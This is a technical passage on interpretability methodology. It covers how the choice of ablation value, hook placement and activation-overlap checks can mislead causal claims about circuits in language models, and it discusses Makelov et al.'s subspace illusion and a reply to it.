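Several comparisons from 2025 and 2026 found that different replacements gave similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for a set of school mathematics problems. Zeroing these heads lowered accuracy by 40.6 points, and using the mean instead lowered it by 36.3 points. *Beyond Importance* (2026) reports that the first MLP in GPT-2 small was the most important component for factual recall under zero ablation, mean ablation and swaps between prompts.

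Agreement between zero ablation and mean ablation is weaker evidence when the mean is close to zero, because the two methods are then almost the same intervention. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) covers seven models. In five of them, the performance drops under the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999, but the mean activations were about 0.0001 or less. In GPT-2, where the means often differed significantly from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. Researchers should therefore check how far apart the two replacement values are before citing such agreement as evidence of robustness.

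The choice of replacement value matters more when researchers keep a proposed circuit and ablate everything else, because they then replace most of the network at once. In *Through the Looking Glass*, zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven points when the experiment removed the important components. When it kept only those components, the model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases under zero ablation and 3% under resampling. Some of the other components normally make the predicted token less likely, so zeroing them raises the circuit's score for a reason unrelated to how the circuit works.

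Zero ablation can make a circuit look worse than mean ablation does. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, removed parts of GPT-2 small while trying to preserve its ability to complete three-letter acronyms. They could shrink the model by no more than about 20% with zero ablation before accuracy collapsed, but with mean ablation they made it 33% smaller and kept 100% accuracy. Readers therefore cannot correct for zero ablation by assuming that it always makes a circuit look better, or always worse.

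A fair comparison of replacement values also needs a test that doesn't favour one of them. One score in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that find circuits, measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the full model's across a range of circuit sizes, where 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues applied the same fast search method to IOI in GPT-2 small with three replacements. Counterfactual values scored 0.03, means 0.29 and optimal constants 0.30. They fitted the constants with less computation than Li and Janson used. They had expected counterfactual values to score best, partly because the evaluation also used counterfactual values outside the circuit.

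Mueller and colleagues also tested the search on a model they had trained to contain a known circuit, so they could check the answers directly. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, means scored 0.78, optimal constants 0.77 and counterfactual values 0.73. This is only one small model, but the result suggests that the large advantage on GPT-2 came at least partly from using the same replacement in the search and the test. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), several search methods that did well with counterfactual values did much less well with zeros, which is further evidence that results depend on the replacement.

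### Zeroing one attention head

Even a researcher who has settled on zero can write it in the wrong place. Each head in an attention layer produces its own vector, and an output projection, which is a matrix W, then mixes these vectors into one update to the residual stream. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the layer's output as

a = Σᵢ ξᵢ hᵢ Wᵢ

where hᵢ is the vector from head i, Wᵢ is the part of the projection that applies to it, and ξᵢ is a switch. Setting ξᵢ to 0 removes that head's contribution and leaves the others alone.

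A common shortcut is to attach a hook (code that intercepts a value while the model runs) to the output of the whole attention layer and zero a slice the size of one head. By that point, the projection has already mixed the heads. Suppose two heads output p and q, and the projection turns them into (p + q, p − q). Correctly removing the first head gives (q, −q). Zeroing the first slot of the mixed output gives (0, p − q), which still contains information from both heads.

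Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this error in existing code and measured its consequences. Huang gave GPT-2 small sequences of four words followed by the first three again, so the correct next word was the fourth. Huang ablated each of the 144 heads once with the faulty hook and once with a hook placed before the projection, and recorded how much the log-probability of the correct word fell. The effects measured with the two hooks had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

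Huang then tested the correct version against matched controls, using half of 200 examples to choose the five heads and the other half to test them. Ablating the chosen heads lowered the log-probability by an average of 0.412 per head. The average was 0.029 across 1,000 random sets of five heads, and 0.051 across 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads. None of the random sets had as large an effect as the chosen five.

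The evidence that these heads matter specifically for copying was weaker. Huang compared their effect on copying with their effect on arithmetic, and the difference was not clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078). In a larger run planned in advance, it was weaker still (p = 0.274). Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a similar problem with whole circuits in five newer models. With one of their two search methods, ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.7 points more than ablating the circuits for other tasks. Their conclusions held under both zero and mean ablation, so changing the replacement value would not have revealed the lack of specificity.

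Matched controls show that the chosen heads are unusual, but they don't separate deletion from spoofing. The control heads were also zeroed, so the comparison controls for the disruption that zeroing a typical head causes. But zeroing a head with a large average output may disrupt the model more than zeroing its neighbours would, whatever information the head carries. Huang acknowledges that zeros take the model off its usual distribution but did not repeat the test with means or resampled values.

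### Matching the value to the claim

The replacement value should remove what the claim is about and add as little as possible. The table gives a starting point for common claims and the main reason each choice might mislead.

| Claim | Replacement value | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| "The model can do this task without input-specific information from this component." | Optimal constant | The constant may work through a hidden pathway. |
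| "We can delete this component from the deployed model." | Zero, or the mean if a fixed offset will remain | The result describes the edited model, not how the original works. |
| "This component carries no information that the task needs." | Resampled value | The new value may clash with the rest of the prompt. |
| "This head passes on which name appears twice." | Value from a counterfactual prompt that changes only the repeated name | The two prompts may differ in more than the intended respect. |
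| "This diagram explains how the network does the task." | Causal scrubbing | A rise in loss does not show which part of the diagram is wrong. |
| "The output tolerates small errors at this site." | Gaussian noise, scaled to the natural variation there | Too little noise has no effect, and too much creates unnatural states. |
| "On real inputs, later layers use this activation." | Counterfactual value, with a resampled value as a check | Both values are natural alone, but neither need be natural in context. |

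## Measure whether the intervened state is supported

An activation copied from another input is natural on its own, but combining it with the original context may create an unnatural state. Before measuring how natural that state is, an analyst has to decide how much of the context to hold fixed and which inputs to use for comparison.

### What to hold fixed

If the context is the exact input, every patch that changes an activation violates overlap. The test would then reject both a patch between two nearly identical prompts and one that multiplies an activation by 1,000, so the analyst has to condition on something coarser than the exact input.

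Epidemiologists also condition on summaries of a patient's characteristics. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to justify this. The first is to find a summary that contains all the information in those characteristics that predicts the treatment. If doctors choose the treatment partly by age and otherwise at random, overlap at each age is enough. This approach cannot work for a network, because the exact input predicts the activation perfectly.

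The second way is to find a summary that contains everything relevant to the outcome under each treatment. Overlap then has to hold only among patients with the same summary. For networks, this suggests that the context should include whatever later layers combine with the value at the site.

The earlier constructed network with two equal units illustrates the rule. Its output is a + 10 · max(0, |a − b| − 1), so when an experimenter overwrites a, the output also depends on b, and the context has to include b. Only one value of a occurs for each value of b, so overlap fails. Without the second term, the output is just a, the context can be empty, and any value that a takes on some real input passes. The two networks have identical natural activations, so an experimenter cannot tell from the activations alone whether a patch has good overlap.

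Researchers seldom know what later layers combine with the site, and the experiment is often meant to find out. They instead choose a context that fits the claim, such as the prompt template, the rest of the layer's state or the class of answer. Grant and colleagues use the class that the intervention is meant to produce, and call a state divergent if it lies outside the support for that class. For example, if a patch is meant to make the model answer "Mary" but produces a state that occurs only when the model answers "John", that state is divergent.

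A larger context makes the test stricter. As *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains, adjusting for more characteristics usually makes it more plausible that an observational study has dealt with confounding, but also makes the treatment more predictable, which weakens overlap. An experimenter who overwrites activations has no confounding to remove, but has a different reason to enlarge the context, because later layers may use the extra information together with the value at the site.

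### Which inputs count as natural

The narrowest common reference distribution is a set of templated prompts. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, use prompts such as "The keys near the cabinet", built from 47 noun pairs and 8 prepositions. They also add hidden pathways to four language models and ensure these are inactive on every benchmark prompt. The pathways might be active on other text, so whether a pathway counts as hidden depends on the reference distribution.

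A researcher could instead use varied examples of the same task, or a sample of the training corpus. Adding more inputs to the reference distribution can only enlarge its support, so the test becomes easier to pass. An activation that occurs only in computer code is natural relative to the whole corpus, even if nothing like it occurs in an IOI sentence.

The reference distribution should match the scope of the claim. For a claim about IOI sentences from 15 templates, sentences from those templates are the right reference. A claim about how the model handles names in general needs a broader sample, and the researcher must also run the interventions on that sample.

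The natural activations should come from the same layer and the same kind of token as the intervened ones. In *In-Distribution Steering*, Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) collect activations at the end of the prompt rather than at the answer token, because the two may have different distributions. Some natural states should also be kept out of fitting the distance measure and used for comparison. States used to fit the measure will tend to look closer than new ones, so comparing against them would make even a harmless intervention look unusual.

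### Separate and joint support

The marginal support of an activation is the set of values it takes, regardless of the other activations. The joint support of several activations is the set of combinations of values that occur. A state can be within the marginal support of every activation but outside their joint support. Liu and Chen designed one kind of hidden pathway to produce such states. It spreads its effect over 128 neurons and keeps each neuron within its range on the benchmark prompts, so only the combination is unnatural.

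Grant and colleagues use a circle to prove that ordinary patching can leave the joint support. Suppose that the natural states for some class fill a disc with centre c and radius r. Take a source state at c + (r, 0) and a target state at c + (0, r), both on the edge of the disc. Copying the first coordinate from the source into the target gives c + (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r

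The patched state is outside the disc, although each of its coordinates came from a natural state. If the source and target are drawn independently and uniformly from the disc, about 9.5% of patches fall outside it, so an experimenter who keeps patching will eventually produce such states.

Grant and colleagues then work out which sets of states avoid the problem. Call a set M closed under patching if swapping any coordinates between any two of its members always gives another member. They prove that M is closed exactly when it is the product of its separate coordinate ranges,

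M = I₁ × I₂ × … × I_d

where Iᵢ is the set of values that coordinate i takes in M. The proof has two directions:

1. Suppose M is this product. A patch replaces a value in Iᵢ with another value in Iᵢ, so the result is still in M.
2. Now suppose M is closed under patching, and choose any combination of values t₁, …, t_d, with each tᵢ taken from Iᵢ. For each i, some state in M has tᵢ as its coordinate i.
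3. Start with the state that has t₁. Patch in t₂ from the second state, then t₃ from the third, and so on. Every intermediate result is in M, and the last one is the chosen combination. M therefore contains every combination.

If M is also convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, it must be a hyper-rectangle, a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. Without convexity, other sets also qualify, such as the four corners of a square. In distributed alignment search, the box's sides would have to be parallel to the axes of the trained rotation.

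This geometric result is the overlap condition in another form. If every value at the site can occur in every context, the joint support is the product of the two separate supports.

However, a continuous activation can be in the support and still be extremely improbable. Suppose two features each follow a standard normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.9. Every point in the plane has positive density, so the joint support is the whole plane and the product condition holds. But the two features almost always have similar values, and some points are so improbable that the network will never reach them in practice.

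The Mahalanobis distance measures this by taking correlations into account. If μ is the mean of the natural states and Σ is their covariance matrix, the distance of a state h is

D = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

For the two features, with h = (x, y), this becomes D² = (x² − 1.8xy + y²) / 0.19. The state (2, 2) has D² = 0.8 / 0.19 = 4.2, so its distance is 2.1. The state (2, −2) has D² = 15.2 / 0.19 = 80, so its distance is 8.9. In both states, each coordinate is 2 standard deviations from its mean. About 12% of natural states are at least as far out as (2, 2), but only about 4 in 10¹⁸ are at least as far out as (2, −2).

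The same comparison works with the second feature as the context. When that feature is −2, the first has a mean of −1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.44, so setting the first to 2 puts it 8.7 standard deviations from that mean.

### Measuring the distance of one state

The checks that need the least compute compare the intervened activation with the original. The norm ratio compares their lengths, and the cosine similarity compares their directions, where 1 means identical directions. Neither is very informative. For example, the states (2, 2) and (2, −2) have the same length, 2.83, so a norm check cannot distinguish them.

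Cosine similarity also fails if all the activations share a large component. For instance, the example could have a third coordinate that is always 100. If a patch then changes (2, 2, 100) to the nearly impossible state (2, −2, 100), the cosine similarity between the two is 0.999. The similarity between (2, 2, 100) and (−2, −2, 100), which are both fairly ordinary natural states, is lower, at 0.998. The patched state has the higher similarity because the patch changed only one coordinate.

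**Mahalanobis distance** is better suited to correlated activations. Vogels and colleagues use it to limit how strongly they steer a model:

1. Collect natural activations for prompts on which the model shows the target behaviour, and others for prompts on which it does not.
2. Use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which these activations vary most, and keep only those directions. Distances become less informative in high dimensions, and estimating a distribution there takes far more data.
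3. Compute Mahalanobis distances to the group with the target behaviour.
4. Treat a state as out of distribution if its distance is above the 95th percentile for the natural states.

This check does not detect an intervention that changes only the directions that PCA discarded. Liu and Chen keep 200 dimensions and add a term for whatever lies outside them, so their check detects these changes too.

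The cut-off in step 4 adapts to the number of dimensions, unlike a fixed one. For normally distributed activations in d dimensions, the average of D² is d, so a typical natural state has a distance of about √d. The divergence check in *reward-lens* flags any activation with D > 2 by default. One of the models in its experiments has 4,096-dimensional activations, so a typical distance would be about 64. If the fitted distribution were accurate, the default would flag practically every natural state.

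Mahalanobis distance can also fail badly when the natural states form clusters. The feature h from the earlier examples is always +1 or −1, with a mean of 0. The value 0 never occurs, but its Mahalanobis distance is 0, the lowest possible.

**Nearest-neighbour distance** handles this case. The analyst computes the distance from the intervened state to every natural state in the sample and takes the smallest, which here is 1. This result depends on the sample. In high dimensions even a new natural state may be far from every recorded one, so the analyst needs to compare the result with the nearest-neighbour distances of held-out natural states.

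A related check in epidemiology is whether each treated patient lies within the convex hull of the untreated patients and vice versa. A group's convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of its members. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014), which concerns deaths from severe sepsis, calls this condition interpolation overlap, because estimates then require interpolation but no extrapolation. Passing this check is only weak evidence that a network's intervened state is supported. For example, h = 0 lies in the convex hull of −1 and +1, but it switched on a unit that was silent at both values.

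**Local PCA distance** allows for natural states that lie along a curve. The analyst uses PCA to fit a flat surface through the natural states nearest the intervened one, then measures the intervened state's distance from that surface. Liu and Chen use the 30 nearest neighbours and keep enough directions to cover 95% of their variance.

Suppose the natural states lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Near (1, 0) the circle is almost a vertical line, so local PCA fits that line and gives the state (1.2, 0) a distance of 0.2. The state (1, 3) is 2.2 away from the circle, yet its distance from the same line is about 0. Grant and colleagues describe the measure as using the surface fitted at the nearest natural state, which avoids this problem. But their formula takes the smallest distance to any fitted surface, which would give (1, 3) a distance of about 0. Reporting the nearest-neighbour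 distance as well would reveal such cases.

These measures can all miss a joint violation if the analyst applies them to the wrong vector. *reward-lens* compares a patched component's activation with that component's own distribution, so an activation copied from another natural input will pass about as often as any natural activation, whatever the rest of the prompt contains. To test joint support, the analyst can join the activations of the site and its context into one vector and measure that. For an attention head, a simpler option is to measure the residual stream after the layer has added the head's output, because that sum includes both the new value and part of its context.

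A large distance doesn't mean that a result is misleading. In Liu and Chen's tests, nearest-neighbour and local PCA distances were poor at identifying misleading successes.

### Comparing sets of states

Grant and colleagues compared natural and intervened states for three methods. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that states must move to turn one set into the other. If the sets are the same size, this means pairing each intervened state with a different natural one so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. Because the measure is an average, a few extreme cases may barely change it. If 99 of 100 intervened states exactly match the natural states they are paired with and the last pair is 10 units apart, the earth mover's distance is only 0.1.

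For mean-difference patching, Grant and colleagues added the difference between two conditions' average activations to an activation in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They did this for 100 contexts at four token positions and averaged the results over all layers. They compared the patched activations with activations from prompts that naturally had the property the patch was meant to create.

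They also tested a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents an activation as a combination of a few learned features and rebuilds the activation from them. They compared 2,000 rebuilt activations from layer 25 of the same model with natural ones. For a version of DAS, they compared 1,000 intervened states with natural ones in a 7-billion-parameter model.

With all three methods, the intervened states were farther from the natural states than one set of natural states was from another. This was true even of the sparse autoencoder, which was used only to reproduce the activation, not to change any concept it represents. The comparison shows only that the distributions differ. Grant and colleagues note that it does not invalidate the methods or the claims based on them. They also found that the layer with the smallest earth mover's distance did not necessarily look the least divergent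 in two-dimensional plots.

### A check with a matched control

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) checked their interventions differently. They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its own earlier answer, and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. They wanted to know whether the model works out its confidence when asked or has already stored it just after the answer.

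They first replaced the answer's token embeddings with averages from 100 other trials, which made the reported confidence collapse. Then they restored the original activation at one token position and layer. At layer 25, restoring the newline just after the answer recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token, the control position, recovered effectively nothing (−1.4%).

To see whether the interventions had pushed the model out of distribution, Kumaran and colleagues compared the changes they made with natural differences across 3,000 trials:

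| Measure | Natural pairs of trials, 5th to 95th percentile | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.997 to 1.000 | Above 0.99 |
| Norm ratio | 0.90 to 1.11 | 0.91 to 1.10 |

They conclude that the interventions stayed within the natural range. The norm ratios fit that conclusion, but a cosine similarity just over 0.99 would fall below the natural range, so these summary figures do not establish it for every intervention. The check is also weak because every trial used the same prompt template, and the activations were so similar that even different questions gave cosines of almost 1. As in the example with the shared coordinate of 100, a patch could create a very unusual combination without changing the cosine much.

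The control position is better evidence. At layer 25, before the patch, the activations at both the newline and the next token had a cosine similarity of 0.999 with their original values. The two patches therefore made changes of about the same size by this measure, but only the patch at the newline restored the model's confidence. This makes it unlikely that a disturbance of that size is enough by itself to produce the effect. The comparison does not rule out a hidden pathway that responds only to changes at the newline.

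In a further experiment, Kumaran and colleagues kept the position fixed and changed the source of the activation. They selected 400 trials on which the model reported high confidence, and replaced the newline activation with one from either another high-confidence trial or a low-confidence trial. They matched the trials by question and answer length. Low-confidence activations reduced the reported confidence more than high-confidence activations did. They found the corresponding pattern when they patched into low-confidence trials.

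This rules out the explanation that any foreign activation at the newline has the same effect. But the two kinds of swap may differ in joint support, because a low-confidence activation probably fits less naturally with a question that the model answered confidently. A fuller check would measure how often each combination occurs.

### Strict overlap in high dimensions

A classifier can combine many small differences into one measure of overlap. The analyst mixes equal numbers of natural and intervened states, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. For a state h, the classifier estimates

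e(h) = P(intervened | h)

This score is analogous to the propensity score, a patient's probability of receiving a treatment given their characteristics. Here, the state corresponds to the patient's characteristics, and coming from an intervention corresponds to receiving the treatment. A score of 0.9 means that intervened states are nine times as common as natural ones near h.

Suppose an experimenter takes the two features with a correlation of 0.9 and replaces the first with its value from a random input. Each feature keeps its usual distribution, but the correlation disappears. The best possible classifier would be right about 76% of the time. It would give (2, 2) a score of about 0.06 and (2, −2) a score of almost exactly 1. The problem is much easier to see in the individual scores than in the overall accuracy.

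Many statistical methods assume strict overlap, which means that for some fixed η above zero, every score lies between η and 1 − η. This is a stronger condition than each treatment having a positive probability. D'Amour and colleagues show that under strict overlap, no classifier can be right more than 1 − η of the time, so an accuracy of 99% implies that η is at most 0.01.

The accuracy gives only an upper bound on η. In the example with two features, 76% accuracy implies that η is at most 0.24, but its true value is 0 because the scores get arbitrarily close to 1 for extreme states. D'Amour and colleagues note that strict overlap fails whenever the two groups have different normal distributions, even with a single variable.

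Strict overlap also becomes harder to satisfy as the number of dimensions grows. For groups of equal size, D'Amour and colleagues prove that the average difference between the groups' means, taken over p coordinates, can be no larger than

√(λ / p) · √(1 / (η(1 − η)) − 4)

where λ is the largest variance along any direction, taken from whichever group gives the smaller value. Suppose that the coordinates are independent with a variance of 1, and that η = 0.1. With one coordinate, the means can differ by up to 2.67 standard deviations. With 100 coordinates, the limit on the average difference is 0.27, and with 4,096 it is only 0.04.

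The limit shrinks because small differences add up. Suppose an intervention shifts each of 4,096 independent, normally distributed activations by 0.1 standard deviations. Each shift would be hard to notice on its own, but together they amount to a distance of 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4 standard deviations. The best classifier would then distinguish intervened states from normal ones with 99.9% accuracy.

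Real activations are correlated, so this calculation may exaggerate the problem. If most of the variance lies along a few directions, λ can grow in proportion to p and the limit need not shrink. Even then, the same mathematics with η = 0.1 limits the difference in means to 2.67 standard deviations along any direction. A small absolute change can therefore break strict overlap along directions where natural activations barely vary.

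Overlap is difficult to estimate because, according to D'Amour and colleagues, data can give only a one-sided guarantee about the best η that a population satisfies. A classifier that separates the groups well is evidence of poor overlap, but overlap may still be poor when the classifier fails. The classifier might be too weak to find the difference, or the sample might not include the rare states where the scores are extreme.

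An analyst can make the test easier by keeping only a few directions, such as those with the strongest effect on the next layer. The test then no longer covers differences in the discarded directions, so a good result supports a natural-mechanism claim only if the analyst also shows that those directions don't affect later layers.

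## How an unnatural state can give the right answer for the wrong reason

An intervention can push activations far from their natural values without affecting the output. It can also produce the answer a hypothesis predicts by switching on a part of the network that real inputs never use. The distance from natural activations does not distinguish these cases, so a researcher has to trace the computation after the intervention site.

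### Changes that later layers ignore

The matrix W = (1, −1) from the earlier example ignores any equal change to both coordinates. Grant and colleagues extend this idea from a single matrix to any function ψ, such as everything the network computes after the site. They define the behavioural null-space of ψ over a set of states X as

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}

It contains every change v that leaves the result of ψ the same for every starting state in X. Such changes do not invalidate claims about what ψ computes as a whole.

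The choice of X matters when ψ is not linear. For example, let ψ(x) = max(0, x) and let X contain only −1. Adding 1 to −1 leaves the output at 0, so 1 is in the behavioural null-space, but adding 2 raises the output to 1. Adding 1 to −0.5, which is outside X, also raises the output, to 0.5. Evidence that a change is harmless therefore doesn't cover a larger change in the same direction, or the same change on other inputs.

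A change in the null-space can still alter an intermediate layer's output. If one layer doubles both coordinates and the next applies W, adding (3, 3) to the state (2, 1) changes the intermediate result from (4, 2) to (10, 8), while the final output stays at 2.

### A circuit that flips for two different reasons

Grant and colleagues built a small circuit to show how an intervention can succeed through a hidden pathway. It takes four activations h and computes u = max(0, Wh + b), where W has the rows (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0.5), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, −1, −1), and b is (−0.5, −0.5, 0). Written out, the three units are

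u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score s is the sum of the three units. The circuit answers "class A" if s is above zero and "class B" otherwise.

Each class has two natural states. The class A states average (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the class B states average (0, 0, 1, 0.5). The mean-difference patch therefore adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) to each class B state, which is meant to turn it into a class A state.

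| State | h | u | s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 | A |
| Class A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | A |
| Class B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | B |
| Class B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | B |
| Class B, case 1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 | A |
| Class B, case 2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 | A |

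Both patches give the intended answer. In case 1, the whole score comes from the third unit, which is silent on all four natural states. This is a wrong-mechanism success, in which the intervention gives the expected answer only through a hidden pathway. In case 2, the third unit stays silent and the score comes from the first unit, which also produces the answer for one of the natural class A states.

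Grant and colleagues conclude that the patch crosses the decision boundary "only by activating an off-manifold circuit", where off-manifold means outside the natural states. The arithmetic supports this for case 1 but not for case 2. The patched state in case 2 is still unnatural, because its h₄ is 0.5 and every natural state has an h₄ of 0 or 1, but it reaches the answer through a unit that the circuit normally uses.

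They also report that the flip disappears if they project the patched state onto the convex hull of class A, and they take this as confirmation that the departure from natural states caused the flip. That inference is weak because the projection happens to land on the only point in the hull that the circuit assigns to class B. The hull is the line segment between the two class A states, and both patched states project onto its midpoint, the class A average (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The midpoint scores 0, while every other point on the segment scores above 0. The projection also removes the flip in case 2, where no hidden pathway was involved.

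### Changes that show only in another context

A hidden pathway can be active without affecting the answer in the contexts that a researcher tests. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. To illustrate it, they extend the circuit with a context value c and a third possible answer, C. The three answers now have these scores:

- **A:** u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃
- **B:** 0.25
- **C:** u₃ + c − 1

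The highest score wins, and A wins any tie with B or C.

For the patched state in case 1, A and B both score 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5, so the answer is A until c passes 0.75 and C after that. For the first natural class A state, A and B also score 0.25, but C scores c − 1, so the answer stays A until c passes 1.25. A researcher who tested the patch only at c = 0 would find that it worked, but at c = 1 the patched circuit answers C where a natural class A state gives A.

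The patched state in case 2 produces the same three units as the first natural class A state, so it gives the same answer at every value of c. The unexpected dependence on context comes from the third unit, and being outside the support is not enough on its own to cause it. Grant and colleagues note that nobody can test every context, and recommend at least checking whether an intervention's effect varies between contexts.

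### The subspace illusion

The same thing can happen when a researcher patches a single direction with a value from a real input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input. An input x produces three hidden activations (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x

The first activation varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction causally disconnected. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is 0 on every input. The third carries the input to the output.

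With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching h₁ alone gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. Patching h₂ alone changes nothing, because it is 0 in both runs. But patching along the sum of the two directions, (1, 1, 0)/√2, gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. A successful patch of x should give the same output, but here h₃ still holds the old input.

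The disconnected direction supplies the difference between the two inputs, and the dormant direction supplies the effect on the output. For a direction v that makes an angle α with the disconnected one, the patch works as follows:

1. Let d be the difference between source and base along the disconnected direction. Along the dormant direction there is no difference, so along v the two inputs differ by d · cos α.
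2. The patch adds this amount of v to the base.
3. A share of v points along the dormant direction, so the patch moves the state by d · cos α · sin α along it. The movement along the disconnected direction has no effect.

Movement along the dormant direction is greatest at 45 degrees, where it equals d/2. Training for the largest effect on the output, as DAS does, can therefore favour an even mixture of the two directions.

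Support checks might not expose the problem. The natural states all lie on the line (x, 0, x). The patched state (3, 2, 1) is 2.4 away from that line, but patching h₃, which looks like the right direction, gives (1, 0, 5), which is 2.8 away.

### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers, in layer 9 and later, read this signal. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributed little to the task.

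This MLP turns the residual stream into 3,072 hidden activations, and an output matrix maps these back to 768 numbers. The matrix therefore maps a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions to zero, which leaves many possible disconnected directions.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find two directions at the last token, one in the hidden activations and one in the residual stream after layer 8. They patched along each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names. They also split each direction into a part that later computation reads and a part that it does not read, and patched along each part separately. Every direction in the residual stream is read by at least one later component, so there they counted only what three name movers read as the first part.

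Their main score is the fall in the logit difference as a share of its original value. A score of 0% means the patch has no effect on average, and a score above 100% means it tends to give the wrong name the higher logit. They also report how often the patch flipped the model's answer.

| What the patch replaces | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: all hidden activations | −8% | 0.0% |
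| MLP: the DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: the part that the output matrix reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: the part that the output matrix ignores | 0% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: all of it | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: the DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: the part that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: the part that they ignore | 13.9% | 0.4% |

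Replacing the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name, but replacing one direction within it removed almost half the logit difference. Removing the part of that direction that the rest of the model ignores eliminated most of this effect, even though that part has no effect by itself. The residual stream direction kept nearly all its effect in the same test. Makelov and colleagues also found that the MLP normally writes little information about name order to the name mover heads, but writes a strong signal after the patch.

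Makelov and colleagues got these results on names, objects, places and a template that they had kept out of training, so memorised details cannot explain them. The pattern also appears in subspaces with more than one dimension. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP lowered the logit difference by 62% and flipped 13% of answers, while patching one of the same size in the residual stream lowered it by 190% and flipped 89%.

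In the most informative check, Makelov and colleagues used an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its output was as large as the real MLP's. They trained DAS to find a direction in the random MLP's hidden activations, patched along it, and added the resulting change in the random MLP's output to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than patching along the direction found in the real MLP. The random MLP had learned nothing about names, so DAS can evidently find an effective direction in a layer that plays no part in the task.

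### Facts that a layer may not store

The second experiment tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) used 40 pairs of facts covering eight relations, such as which city a landmark is in. For each pair, they trained a direction in an MLP to make the model give the second fact's answer when asked about the first.

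The trained directions could change the answer, but the effect disappeared when the directions were restricted to the part that the output matrix reads. Patching the whole MLP activation also had a negligible effect. The difference between the two landmarks' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the part of the direction that the matrix ignores and about 0.4 with the part it reads. The part that the matrix reads, through which the patch has its causal effect, therefore varied less between the landmarks than the ignored part, as in the copying network.

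This matters for methods that edit a model's knowledge, such as ROME, which adds a small correction to an MLP's output matrix so that the model gives a new answer. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's edits by intervening along a single direction, and the two agreed closely in layers 20 to 35. They scored the edits by the share of the available probability that moved to the new answer, with 1 as the maximum. Without the ignored part of the direction, every score was below 0.001. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that never stored the fact. Its success supports a response claim about the edited model, but doesn't show where the original model stored the fact.

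Makelov and colleagues expect this to be common wherever an MLP lies between two components that pass a signal through the residual stream. The MLP's output matrix can usually write in any direction of the stream, including the one that carries the signal, which provides the dormant direction. Its hidden activations usually retain most of the information in the stream, and some of that information lies in the large subspace that the matrix maps to zero. They tested the full illusion on only two tasks, so how often it occurs in practice remains uncertain.

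### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them developed DAS, and Geiger also co-authored the conference version of the paper they criticise. They agree that the geometry will be common, but they consider it ordinary for representations that span many neurons. Real inputs cause some variation in directions that the next matrix ignores, so even a correct direction may include some of that variation.

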